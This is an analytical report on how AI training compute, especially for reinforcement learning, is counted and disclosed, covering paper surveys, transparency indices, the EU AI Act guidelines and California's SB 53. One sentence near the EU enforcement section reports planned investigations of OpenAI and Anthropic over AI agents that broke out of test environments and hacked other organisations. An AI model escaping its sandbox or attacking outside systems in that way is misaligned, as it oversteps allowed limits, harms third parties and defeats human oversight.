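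*Self-ReSET* reports enough to estimate compute from both token counts and GPU-hours. Three passes over 3,000 prompts with 16 rollouts each make 144,000 rollouts, or at most 1.2 billion tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is at most 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in the basic count, or about 1.9 × 10^19 if the average rollout reached a quarter of the length limit. At peak throughput, the 150 GPU-hours would supply 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which implies utilisation of roughly 4% to 14%. Knowing the average rollout length would remove most of that range.

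*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, the Evon report, gives enough detail to check its GPU-hours against its token throughput, though for pre-training rather than RL. In the main stage of continued pre-training, the model processed 974 billion tokens at 10,826 tokens per second per chip. That works out to about 25,000 GPU-hours, close to the 25,147 that the report records.

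## What surveys of papers find about compute disclosure

Few papers allow the kind of cross-check that the *Self-ReSET* and Evon reports do. About half of recent papers at leading natural language processing (NLP) conferences name the chips used, and far fewer mention how long they were used. The surveys behind these figures show which details papers usually include and which they omit, but they don't examine RL post-training separately.

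### Early counts

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, reviewed 1,058 papers to find out how much progress on standard tests depended on computing power. They looked for the number of operations in a single pass through the network and for what they called hardware burden, the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the running time. Hardware burden is the hardware method without the adjustment for utilisation, so it gives the maximum number of operations a run could have performed.

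On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the survey could recover the first figure for 62 of 166 models and the second for 43. On the question-answering test SQuAD, it could recover the first for 3 of 60 models and the second for 16. It found 91 models for CIFAR-10, another image test, but could not calculate the hardware burden of any.

*Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors in Communications of the ACM, examined the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at ICLR, AAAI and NeurIPS in 2021. None reported its training compute in unambiguous terms, such as a number of FLOP. The article doesn't specify how many of these papers were theoretical and had no large training run to report.

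### GPUs in 13,921 NLP papers

In August 2026, Chen, Bao and colleagues published a much larger survey, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, to test whether papers that used more hardware were cited more often. They first had to find out what hardware was used in each of 13,921 main-conference papers at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025.

The survey team converted the papers to text and removed the introductions and related-work sections, which often mention other people's hardware. They split the rest into short overlapping passages and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, list the chips each paper's authors had used and how many. They instructed the model not to guess missing numbers. They then matched each chip name to a catalogue of chips with known peak throughput.

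To test the extraction, one annotator labelled 400 papers by hand and a second labelled 120 of them. The two agreed on the exact chip in 91% of cases and on the number of chips in 88%. Against the hand labels, the language model had an F1 score of 0.93 for chip names and 0.88 for name and number together. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of extractions that were right with the share of chips that the model found. Most of the 400 were EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had said on a checklist that they reported compute details, so the accuracy on older papers is less certain.

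| Papers that name | 2020 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one identifiable GPU model | about 30% | 57% | 49.6% (6,900) |
| A GPU model and the number of GPUs | about 15% | 49% | 38.5% (5,360) |

Reporting clearly improved. Some of the remaining papers had no GPUs to report, for example because they only queried a commercial model, so the table understates how often authors who used GPUs name them. The survey mostly covers small experiments. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 11.7% used nine or more, while R1-Zero used 512.

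A paper that gives only the chip model and the number of chips leaves out two of the four terms in the hardware method, duration and utilisation. Eight A100s could have run for an afternoon or for months. Chen and colleagues therefore checked 240 of the papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each of 16 conference years, for any information about the amount of computing done, such as running times, numbers of runs or token counts. Only 92 (38.3%) had any, and different papers gave different combinations. The team concluded that it couldn't convert these to a common unit such as GPU-hours without adding assumptions, so it used the size of the hardware instead.

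The auditors read only the passages about GPUs that the extraction had found, so they may have missed running times given elsewhere in a paper. If the 38.3% is roughly right for all papers that name a GPU, about 19% of the 13,921 papers both name one and give some indication of how much it was used.

### What developers disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores companies that build large models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, nine of them about compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of that fall may reflect new indicators and a different set of companies. But AI21 Labs, still one of the three highest scorers in 2025, gave no compute figure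 that year after disclosing 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP for its model in 2024.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the index's indicators to individual models. Their sample, published in October 2026, has 41 releases from 17 families, all with open weights. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring, and both authors then checked every decision. They counted only pre-training information and excluded RL.

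| Indicator | What a developer has to state | Releases that met it, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | An amount, usually in FLOP, and how the developer measured or estimated it | 2 (OLMo 2, Cerebras-GPT) |
| Duration | Elapsed time and hardware-hours | 2 (Llama 1, BLOOM) |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips | 19 |
| Provider | Who supplied the computing | 17 |
| Data size | The amount of training data | 37 |

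The first two rows understate how much papers disclose, because the indicators are strict. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives a pre-training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it received no credit for compute because it didn't explain how Meta arrived at the number. DeepSeek-V3, whose report lists GPU-hours by stage, received credit for its hardware but not for compute or duration.

Readers can also estimate pre-training compute for most of these models when the developer doesn't report it. The weights are public, so anyone can look up the number of parameters (P), and 37 of the 41 releases state the size of the training data. If the number of passes over the data is also known, readers can calculate the total training tokens (D), and 6 × P × D gives a reasonable estimate. This method doesn't work for RL, because readers can't calculate how many tokens the model generated from the size of the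 prompt dataset.

Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of successive releases in ten families. The total score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the four compute indicators, later releases lost credit ten times and gained it six times:

- Llama 2 lost credit for hardware and duration and gained it for naming the provider. Llama 3.1 regained the hardware credit.
- DeepSeek-V3 gained credit for hardware, and V3.2 lost it.
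- OLMo 2 gained credit for compute used. OLMo 3 lost that and the provider but gained hardware, and its total score didn't change.
- The second version of LLM360's K2 lost both hardware and provider.

A loss means that the later model's documents neither met the requirement nor stated that the earlier description still applied, even if the developer withdrew nothing.

### Testing the reporting norms on RL runs

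The estimated operation counts of R1-Zero and the long ScaleRL run overlap, so the two runs are a good test of the disclosure norms that researchers and conferences have proposed. The test is whether honest answers from both teams would show which run did more arithmetic.

*Please Report Your Compute* asks authors to report the total FLOP of the final training run and the number format they used. It considers a report more rigorous if it also covers earlier experiments, and it calls training time and hardware alone "not an acceptable substitute". Of all the norms, it comes closest to settling what counts as training compute, which it defines as the operations that chips perform when training a model. Read literally, this includes generating rollouts in reinforcement learning (RL). But the paper has no rules for RL, where the total can double depending on which phases authors count. Two totals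 are comparable only if both papers list the phases they include.

The transparency index's compute indicator requires a figure to one significant digit, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the method used to estimate it. Even that coarse rounding would be much more precise than the tenfold ranges readers now have to accept for many RL runs, but the figure combines all stages of training. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and R1-Zero's RL added at most about 1% to it, so the total rounds to 3 × 10^24 with or without the RL. Another team could start from the same base model, use a tenth of the compute for RL and report the same number. The duration indicator doesn't require a breakdown by stage either. A separate indicator requires a compute figure that includes research and experiments, which the final-run figure leaves out.

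Authors at the NLP conference EMNLP 2025 filled in a checklist whose question C1 covers the number of parameters, the computational budget and the computing infrastructure. They could answer it fully with a model size, a number of GPU-hours and a type of chip. For R1-Zero and ScaleRL, such answers would give almost the same number of GPU-hours on two different chips, and readers would still have to guess the utilisation.

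In 2026, CVPR, a large annual conference on computer vision, required every author to submit a separate Compute Reporting Form. The compulsory part covers hardware and takes about five minutes. One optional section covers the compute needed to reproduce the main result and the strongest baseline, and another covers all development compute, including failed attempts. Authors can also upload anonymised training logs.

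A completed form would report compute for the final run separately from the rest of the project, which hardly any RL paper does. The compulsory part alone would not show whether training took an hour or a month. Under the guidelines, authors with mixed hardware should enter the main configuration and describe the rest in a comment. This works poorly for RL when one type of chip generates the rollouts and another trains the model.

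CVPR publishes only aggregated results from the form, so readers can't use it to compare two papers. It also promised to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. CVPR announced the release of its compute report on 28 October 2026. In the blog post *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, mlhonk, who attended the conference, describes the main finding as a strong correlation between acceptance and the number of GPUs, and suggests that authors with more GPUs can run more experiments until something works. If so, the optional figures for development compute matter most.

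### Reasons for not reporting, and replies

Authors must submit CVPR's form, but they may leave out the data and explain why. CVPR lists limited time, proprietary constraints, competition and institutional policies as possible reasons.

Commercial secrecy is the most serious of these. A FLOP total gives clues to a closed model's size, its developer's budget and, as SemiAnalysis suggested in DeepSeek's case, how many chips the developer has. The usual reply is that a rounded total reveals little about the method. Some companies also disclose a great deal without obvious harm. IBM scored 95 out of 100 on the transparency index, and Reflection AI published nearly every input for Beam's pre-training. The largest American developers have less reason to follow them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies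 want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one.

Publishing a rounded compute total may be harmless, but for RL it isn't enough to compare two runs. A reader also needs the number of rollouts, their lengths and the share discarded, and those are part of the recipe. A company could reasonably publish the total and withhold the rest. Protecting the recipe doesn't justify leaving these details out of academic papers that already release their code and data.

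The effort of reporting compute is a weaker objection to disclosure. CVPR accepts estimates from cloud bills, cluster logs, or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs, and expects the optional section on the main result to take 10 to 15 minutes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies already track computing by project and that the big cloud providers give customers tools to do this. The companies lack a common standard, comparable to the accounting rules that let investors compare companies' finances.

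Counting operations is harder than adding up hours. Sevilla and co-authors found that profilers, which measure what software does as it runs, sometimes overcounted or undercounted operations, and they asked the makers of training frameworks to build in a reliable counter. For RL, the counter would have to cover generation and scoring as well as model updates. Failed and exploratory runs take more work to document, particularly if nobody kept records at the time, so the objection that reporting takes too much effort is stronger for them.

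Authors seldom admit to embarrassment over wasted compute, but CVPR seems to have expected it. It promises in its guidelines that heavy use of compute carries no penalty and that reviewers won't see the data. Some evidence suggests that authors with a lot of hardware have little to fear. In the NLP survey, Chen and colleagues found that papers reporting ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentage points higher in citations within their topic and year. But they didn't measure how readers would react to failed runs or 1% utilisation, which are more awkward to report than a large cluster. CVPR's efficiency awards could make reporting worse, since they partly depend on compute per unit of improvement and so reward authors who underestimate their compute.

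Finally, some authors can't report the hardware because they don't know what was used. A study that sends requests to a commercial model over the internet, through an API, may depend on a lot of computing without naming any GPUs. Chen and colleagues warn against treating such work as if it used no compute. The same problem arises in RL runs that rely on a commercial model, as those by Gill and colleagues did. Researchers can still report which model they used, how many tokens they sent and received, and what they paid. Only the provider can convert those figures into a count of operations. CSET proposes that compute providers issue usage reports in a standard format.

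## The European Union's rules for counting training compute

A company that offers a large AI model in the European Union needs to know how many operations went into training it to work out which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act sets one compute threshold, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two more and include an annex on what to count and how. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

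### What depends on the count

| Question | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | Over 10^23 FLOP, and it generates language, or images or video from text | The provider documents the model, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data |
| Does it pose systemic risk? | Over 10^25 FLOP, cumulatively | The provider also notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces its risks, reports serious incidents and protects it against attack |
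| Is a company that modifies someone else's model a provider too? | Over a third of the original model's training compute | The company takes on a provider's duties |

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. The Commission chose it as the typical amount of compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. An unusually capable model can be general-purpose even if its training compute was below that figure, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP.

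The Act itself sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to pose systemic risk. The provider can contest this but bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will cross it. Because companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before pre-training starts. In the notification, providers give the compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring. The Commission counts all work a provider does on a model after the start of its large pre-training run as development of the same model, so RL post-training adds to the total,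 even after release. RL is the hardest part to estimate in advance, since rollouts can grow tenfold during a run and a filter may discard more of them as the model improves.

The one-third test applies when a different company does the modifying. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a fixed value instead:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model has systemic risk
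- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it does not

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the real test, because most original models used more compute than the threshold the fallback is calculated from. If the original model used just under 10^25 FLOP, a company that knew this could use almost 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider, while a company that did not know could use only a hundredth of that.

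A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

### Two definitions of training compute

The Commission's annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount used for training. A provider may therefore need two totals for one model, a cumulative one to compare with the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a narrower one for the other tests.

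The cumulative total covers all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes the forward passes that generated synthetic data (training data written by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded samples also count, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. When a model starts from existing weights, the total also includes the compute that trained them.

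Providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations, safety testing and other purely diagnostic work
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, or value functions that predict how well an attempt will score
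- recomputing activations to save memory

Providers "need not" include these operations but may, so two providers could lawfully report different totals for identical training runs, for example if only one counted recomputation.

The exclusion for parent models covers the compute used to train them but not the compute used to run them. If a developer uses a large model to generate a private dataset for a smaller one, those forward passes count towards the smaller model's total. They do not count if the developer publishes the dataset because, according to the Commission, published synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer could therefore lower its total by publishing the dataset, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

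All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. An operation on 4-bit numbers adds as much to the total as one on 16-bit numbers, although it needs much less hardware.

### Applying the annex to an RL run

The annex does not mention rollouts. The table shows how its rules seem to apply to the parts of an RL run.

| Part of the run | Cumulative total | Narrower total |
|---|---|---|
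| Forward and backward passes of the update | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts that the run trains on | Almost certainly counts | Unclear |
| Generating rollouts that the run discards | Almost certainly counts | Unclear, probably not |
| Reference model and recalculated old probabilities | Probably counts | Unclear |
| Running a reward model or judge | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training a reward model or value function | Need not count | Probably not |
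| Attempts at test problems | Need not count | Probably not |
| Failed runs and searches for settings | Need not count | Probably not |

A rollout fits the description of synthetic data because the model writes it and then trains on it. The Commission's general rule would cover it anyway, because the model could not have improved without it. Discarded rollouts closely resemble the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, so the compute total for the SemiAnalysis run would have to include all its rollouts, even the 60% that were thrown away.

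Under the narrower definition, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate rollouts counts. The update cannot happen without rollouts, and their scores and token probabilities go into the loss. But "directly" presumably excludes something, and the annex discusses synthetic data only in connection with the cumulative total. The argument for excluding rollouts seems slightly stronger, and only the update's compute would then count.

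The choice matters because the one-third test uses the narrower definition for any original model without systemic risk. In the basic count for an RL run, the total including generation is a third larger than the update alone (8NT against 6NT, for N parameters and T tokens). If the run discards 60% of its generated tokens before the update, the total is 83% larger than the update. By Gill and colleagues' formula, the total for their customer-service run was about nine times the update.

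**Judges.** The exclusion for reward models covers only their training. The annex does not address the compute used to run one on every rollout, which arguably contributes to the model's capabilities. Counting that compute can matter a great deal, since running a large judge more than doubled the total in the earlier worked example.

ScaleRL's regular tests used about a fifth as many rollouts as a standard run generated for training. The EU rules don't require these test rollouts to be counted as training compute if the team used the results only for measurement.

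The Commission's count excludes compute spent on failed experiments in generating synthetic data but includes compute spent on discarded samples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the two can be hard to distinguish. A group of eight failed attempts within a continuing run looks like discarded samples, while a run that collapses and makes the team start again from the base model looks more like a failed experiment.

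The annex gives the same two formulas that researchers use, and both need adjusting for RL. Its general architecture method multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a full pass, which is a forward pass plus a backward pass. Every forward pass in pre-training has a backward pass, but generation in RL uses only forward passes. The formula as printed would therefore give 12NT for an RL run that takes 8NT, while counting only full passes would give 6NT.

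The Commission limits the shortcut 6 × P × D to some dense models, with P defined as the total number of parameters, and gives no equivalent for mixture-of-experts models. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP if P includes all 671 billion parameters, far above the systemic-risk threshold, but 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P includes only the 37 billion active ones, well below it.

The other problem is that the shortcut ignores attention. A footnote restricts the formula to models with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their input. Any large language model meets that condition, since one with 8 billion parameters would fail it only at around 96 billion tokens. The footnote appears to misstate a condition in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the annex cites for the formula. That paper compares the model's width, not its parameter count, with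 a twelfth of the input length. Qwen2.5's 7-billion-parameter model has a width of 3,584, which equals a twelfth of the input length at about 43,000 tokens. Agent rollouts are often longer than that.

### GPU utilisation and the 30% margin

Providers may use any method as long as they judge their estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

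For the hardware method, the Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" but does not define it. The formula gives a number of operations only if utilisation means the achieved share of peak throughput. But the "GPU utilisation" shown in Nvidia's monitoring software is the share of time a chip was running any program. During generation, that figure can be close to 100% while the chip performs 1% of the arithmetic it could. Model FLOPs utilisation fits best because it leaves out recomputed activations.

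Averaging can cause errors even with the right definition. When a run uses several types of chip, the annex's method averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips, and then multiplies by an average utilisation. Suppose 100 training chips with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s run at 40%, while 300 generating chips with a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s run at 3%. Calculating each group separately and adding the results gives 58,000 TFLOP/s. Using the averages gives about 86,000, because this applies some of the training chips' high utilisation to the faster generating chips. The error is 32% of the reported figure, just outside the margin.

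The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in both of its worked examples of the hardware method. One example is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100 hours, and the method gives a total of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the architecture method, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this total, three times the largest dataset among the other examples. The 50% assumption therefore looks too high even in the Commission's own example.

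An estimate that assumes 50% utilisation stays within the margin only if actual utilisation was between 35% and 65%, so an estimate within the margin can be at most 1.43 times the actual compute. The next table applies the 50% assumption to four runs, using the chips' BF16 peak.

| Run | FLOP at 50% utilisation | FLOP estimated from tokens | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 4.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
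| Beam, pre-training | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| R1-Zero, RL | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.6 to 3.2 × 10^22 | 6 to 29 times |
| Long ScaleRL run | 4.5 × 10^23 | 0.3 to 1.4 × 10^22 | 30 to 130 times |

DeepSeek-V3 is at the edge of the margin, and both RL runs are far outside it. Beam's RL campaign used 7 million GPU-hours, which at 50% utilisation would come to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the systemic-risk threshold on its own. The total for pre-training and RL, ignoring the short midtraining, exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if utilisation during RL was above about 12%. Actual utilisation was probably lower, but Reflection AI has not published it.

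The Commission asks for the utilisation that a provider achieved or expects and does not recommend 50%. A provider can also avoid the problem by counting its own tokens. Assuming 50% is riskier for outsiders who know only the GPU-hours, such as a company that has to estimate an original model's compute for the one-third test. If the company overestimates that compute, its threshold will be too high and it could wrongly conclude that it is not a provider.

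### The one-third test for DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained both V3 and R1, so the one-third test did not apply to it. If another company had made R1 from V3's base model, the threshold would have been about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used in V3's pre-training. The table shows the most compute that the 512 H800s could have supplied for R1 if every chip had run at its BF16 peak throughout.

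| Work included | GPU-hours | Maximum FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4% |
| R1 and its fine-tuning data | 46,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 5% |
| R1, its data and R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.2 × 10^23 | 16% |

The last row is probably too broad. R1-Zero was a separate model, and its training would likely be exempt, either as exploratory work or as the training of a parent model. Even including R1-Zero and assuming FP8's doubled peak speed, the maximum would be 32%, just under a third. The company would therefore not have become a provider, regardless of utilisation, rollout length or whether rollouts count. The real share was much lower, at most about 1% for R1-Zero's RL.

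GPU-hours would be a poor substitute for operations in a larger project. A third of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training hours is 888,000, but reinforcement learning that performed as few operations per GPU-hour as R1-Zero's would need between 3.5 million and 18 million hours to reach a third of V3's pre-training operations. A company that counted hours instead of operations could therefore take on a provider's duties far too early.

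If DeepSeek had kept V3's size and token count secret, the fallback threshold would have applied, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 33 times lower. Training R1-Zero alone may have used almost that much. If the rest of the 147,000 GPU-hours yielded the same FLOP per hour, the whole project used between 0.9 and 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it could fall on either side of the threshold.

### The objection to tracking synthetic data

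Before the Commission finished the guidelines, Microsoft's German subsidiary asked it to drop the requirement to count synthetic data. The request is in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which the subsidiary sent to the economy ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025. The document is unsigned, but the German parliament's register of lobbyists lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the company behind it (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

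Microsoft argued that a synthetic dataset rarely ends up whole in the final training mix, so the compute behind it has no direct connection to the model. It also said that isolating the compute behind the portions a developer does use is "technically infeasible". The Commission kept the requirement. Counting discarded samples partly addresses the second objection, because a developer that has to count all 100 samples does not need to trace the compute behind the 10 it used.

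Some compute is still hard to count under these rules. A company might generate one dataset for several models, and the annex does not explain how to divide the compute between them. It might also reuse text that another team generated years earlier without logging the compute. Developers also use other companies' models, and only those companies can count the operations.

The objection is weakest for RL because the same system generates the rollouts, filters them and trains on them, usually within minutes or hours, and can log every token.

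There are also good reasons to count generation. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute explicitly includes synthetic data generation. If only training updates counted, a developer could stay below a threshold by generating many attempts and training on the best few. When one attempt in a hundred succeeds, generating a successful one takes over 30 times as many operations as training on it once.

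Microsoft's *Key concerns* also objects that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, which makes reported figures hard to compare. It criticizes a proposal in the draft guidelines to treat a modified model as posing systemic risk if the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft warned that this would discourage small safety improvements to models just below the threshold. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifications that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. Despite its criticisms, Microsoft accepted compute as the most practical proxy for now, partly because providers already have to track it to report their energy consumption.

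### Revisions and enforcement

The Commission promised to review the guidelines as soon as experience or new technology made it necessary, but it does not appear to have revised them since July 2025. The 10^25 threshold also seems to be unchanged, although the Commission can alter it by a delegated act, without new legislation. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Microsoft wanted the threshold set at 10^26.

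Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, and expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. An amending law that took effect that July postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review notes that the provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned.

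The Commission has been able to enforce those provisions since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk.

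No enforcement action reported so far has challenged a compute estimate. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

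## The 10^26 threshold in California and Anthropic's 2026 disclosure

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. In the text that CounselStack reproduces, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model.

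A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, and both the compute it has used and the compute it intends to use count toward the threshold. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of safety incidents, normally within 15 days, according to the National Law Review. If a developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular risk assessments.

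### What SB 53 leaves open

Reinforcement learning counts toward SB 53's threshold, but the definition doesn't specify which parts of it count. "Computing for" RL most naturally includes generating rollouts, even discarded ones. It is less clear whether the compute used to run a judge model counts, or the compute used to generate synthetic data, which a developer may do long before the "original training run" begins, possibly with a different model. The EU's guidelines address discarded samples, recomputed activations and failed experiments, and allow a 30% margin of error, whereas SB 53's definitions contain no exclusions, estimation method or margin of error.

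These gaps matter only near the threshold, where they can determine whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a model's pre-training took 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP and its RL updates took another 1.5 × 10^25, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold. If the RL run discarded 60% of the tokens it generated, generation took a further 1.25 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26. Even without generation, counting recomputed activations could add about a third to the 9.5 × 10^25 and push it over the threshold.

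The words "integer or floating-point" cover runs that do part of their arithmetic in whole-number formats. Read literally, they also cover the integer arithmetic that chips use to calculate memory addresses, which nobody includes in a FLOP count. The definition does not specify whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. It counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 and keeps the same chips equally busy for the same time roughly doubles its total under the law.

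Developers often make a new model by training an old one further. SB 53 counts the compute from both the original run and the later training, so the total grows with each successive model, and a small update could take the latest one past 10^26. The text is less clear about a company that modifies another developer's model. The model's total seems to include the original run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company that used a few thousand GPU-hours to fine-tune another developer's 2 × 10^26 model would therefore probably not become a frontier developer.

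Lawmakers expected that the threshold would need to change. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. But according to a California Assembly committee analysis, concessions to the bill's opponents included removing the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation and excluding all foundation models below the compute threshold.

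### The cost test in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would have covered a model only if that much computing cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. For models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered one, the cost threshold was $10 million. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the developer would reasonably assess the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when fine-tuning started, and the dollar amounts would rise with inflation.

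Fixing the date of the price was sensible because a later fall in rental prices could not take a model out of scope, but the choice of chip still could. At 40% utilisation in BF16, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. On GB200s it takes about 28 million hours, so the cost would exceed $100 million only at a price above $3.60 an hour. In FP8, at twice the speed and the same utilisation, the price would have to exceed $7.20 an hour.

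An RL run, by contrast, could pass the $100 million cost test while still far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At $2 an hour and 3% utilisation, $100 million of H100 time buys only about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. SB 53 replaced the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue, which is much easier to check.

### Other American laws and bills

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The thresholds are equivalent only if both laws count the same operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers, while SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a customer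 reserved and for how long, but not how many operations the chips performed.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier bills before Congress in early December 2026: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It compares the bills on who would test models and who could block a release, not on how to count compute. The SAFE draft would let a federal body require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities or of the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, and a limit on it would need rules for experiments and failed runs. SB 53 can ignore these because it counts only the compute that went into one model.

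California is already considering further AI rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement from 18 November, recommends baseline standards for all AI companies. Two bills followed on 7 December. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP. SB 27 would slow down the largest developers. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that it would apply to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. This would bring back a dollar test, but one based on actual spending, including staff pay. SB 27 would also cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research and development, including experiments and AI agents,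 so it would require a much wider count than SB 53 does.

### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The post is mainly about pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it also includes a rare disclosure about training compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, and public estimates had typically been too high.

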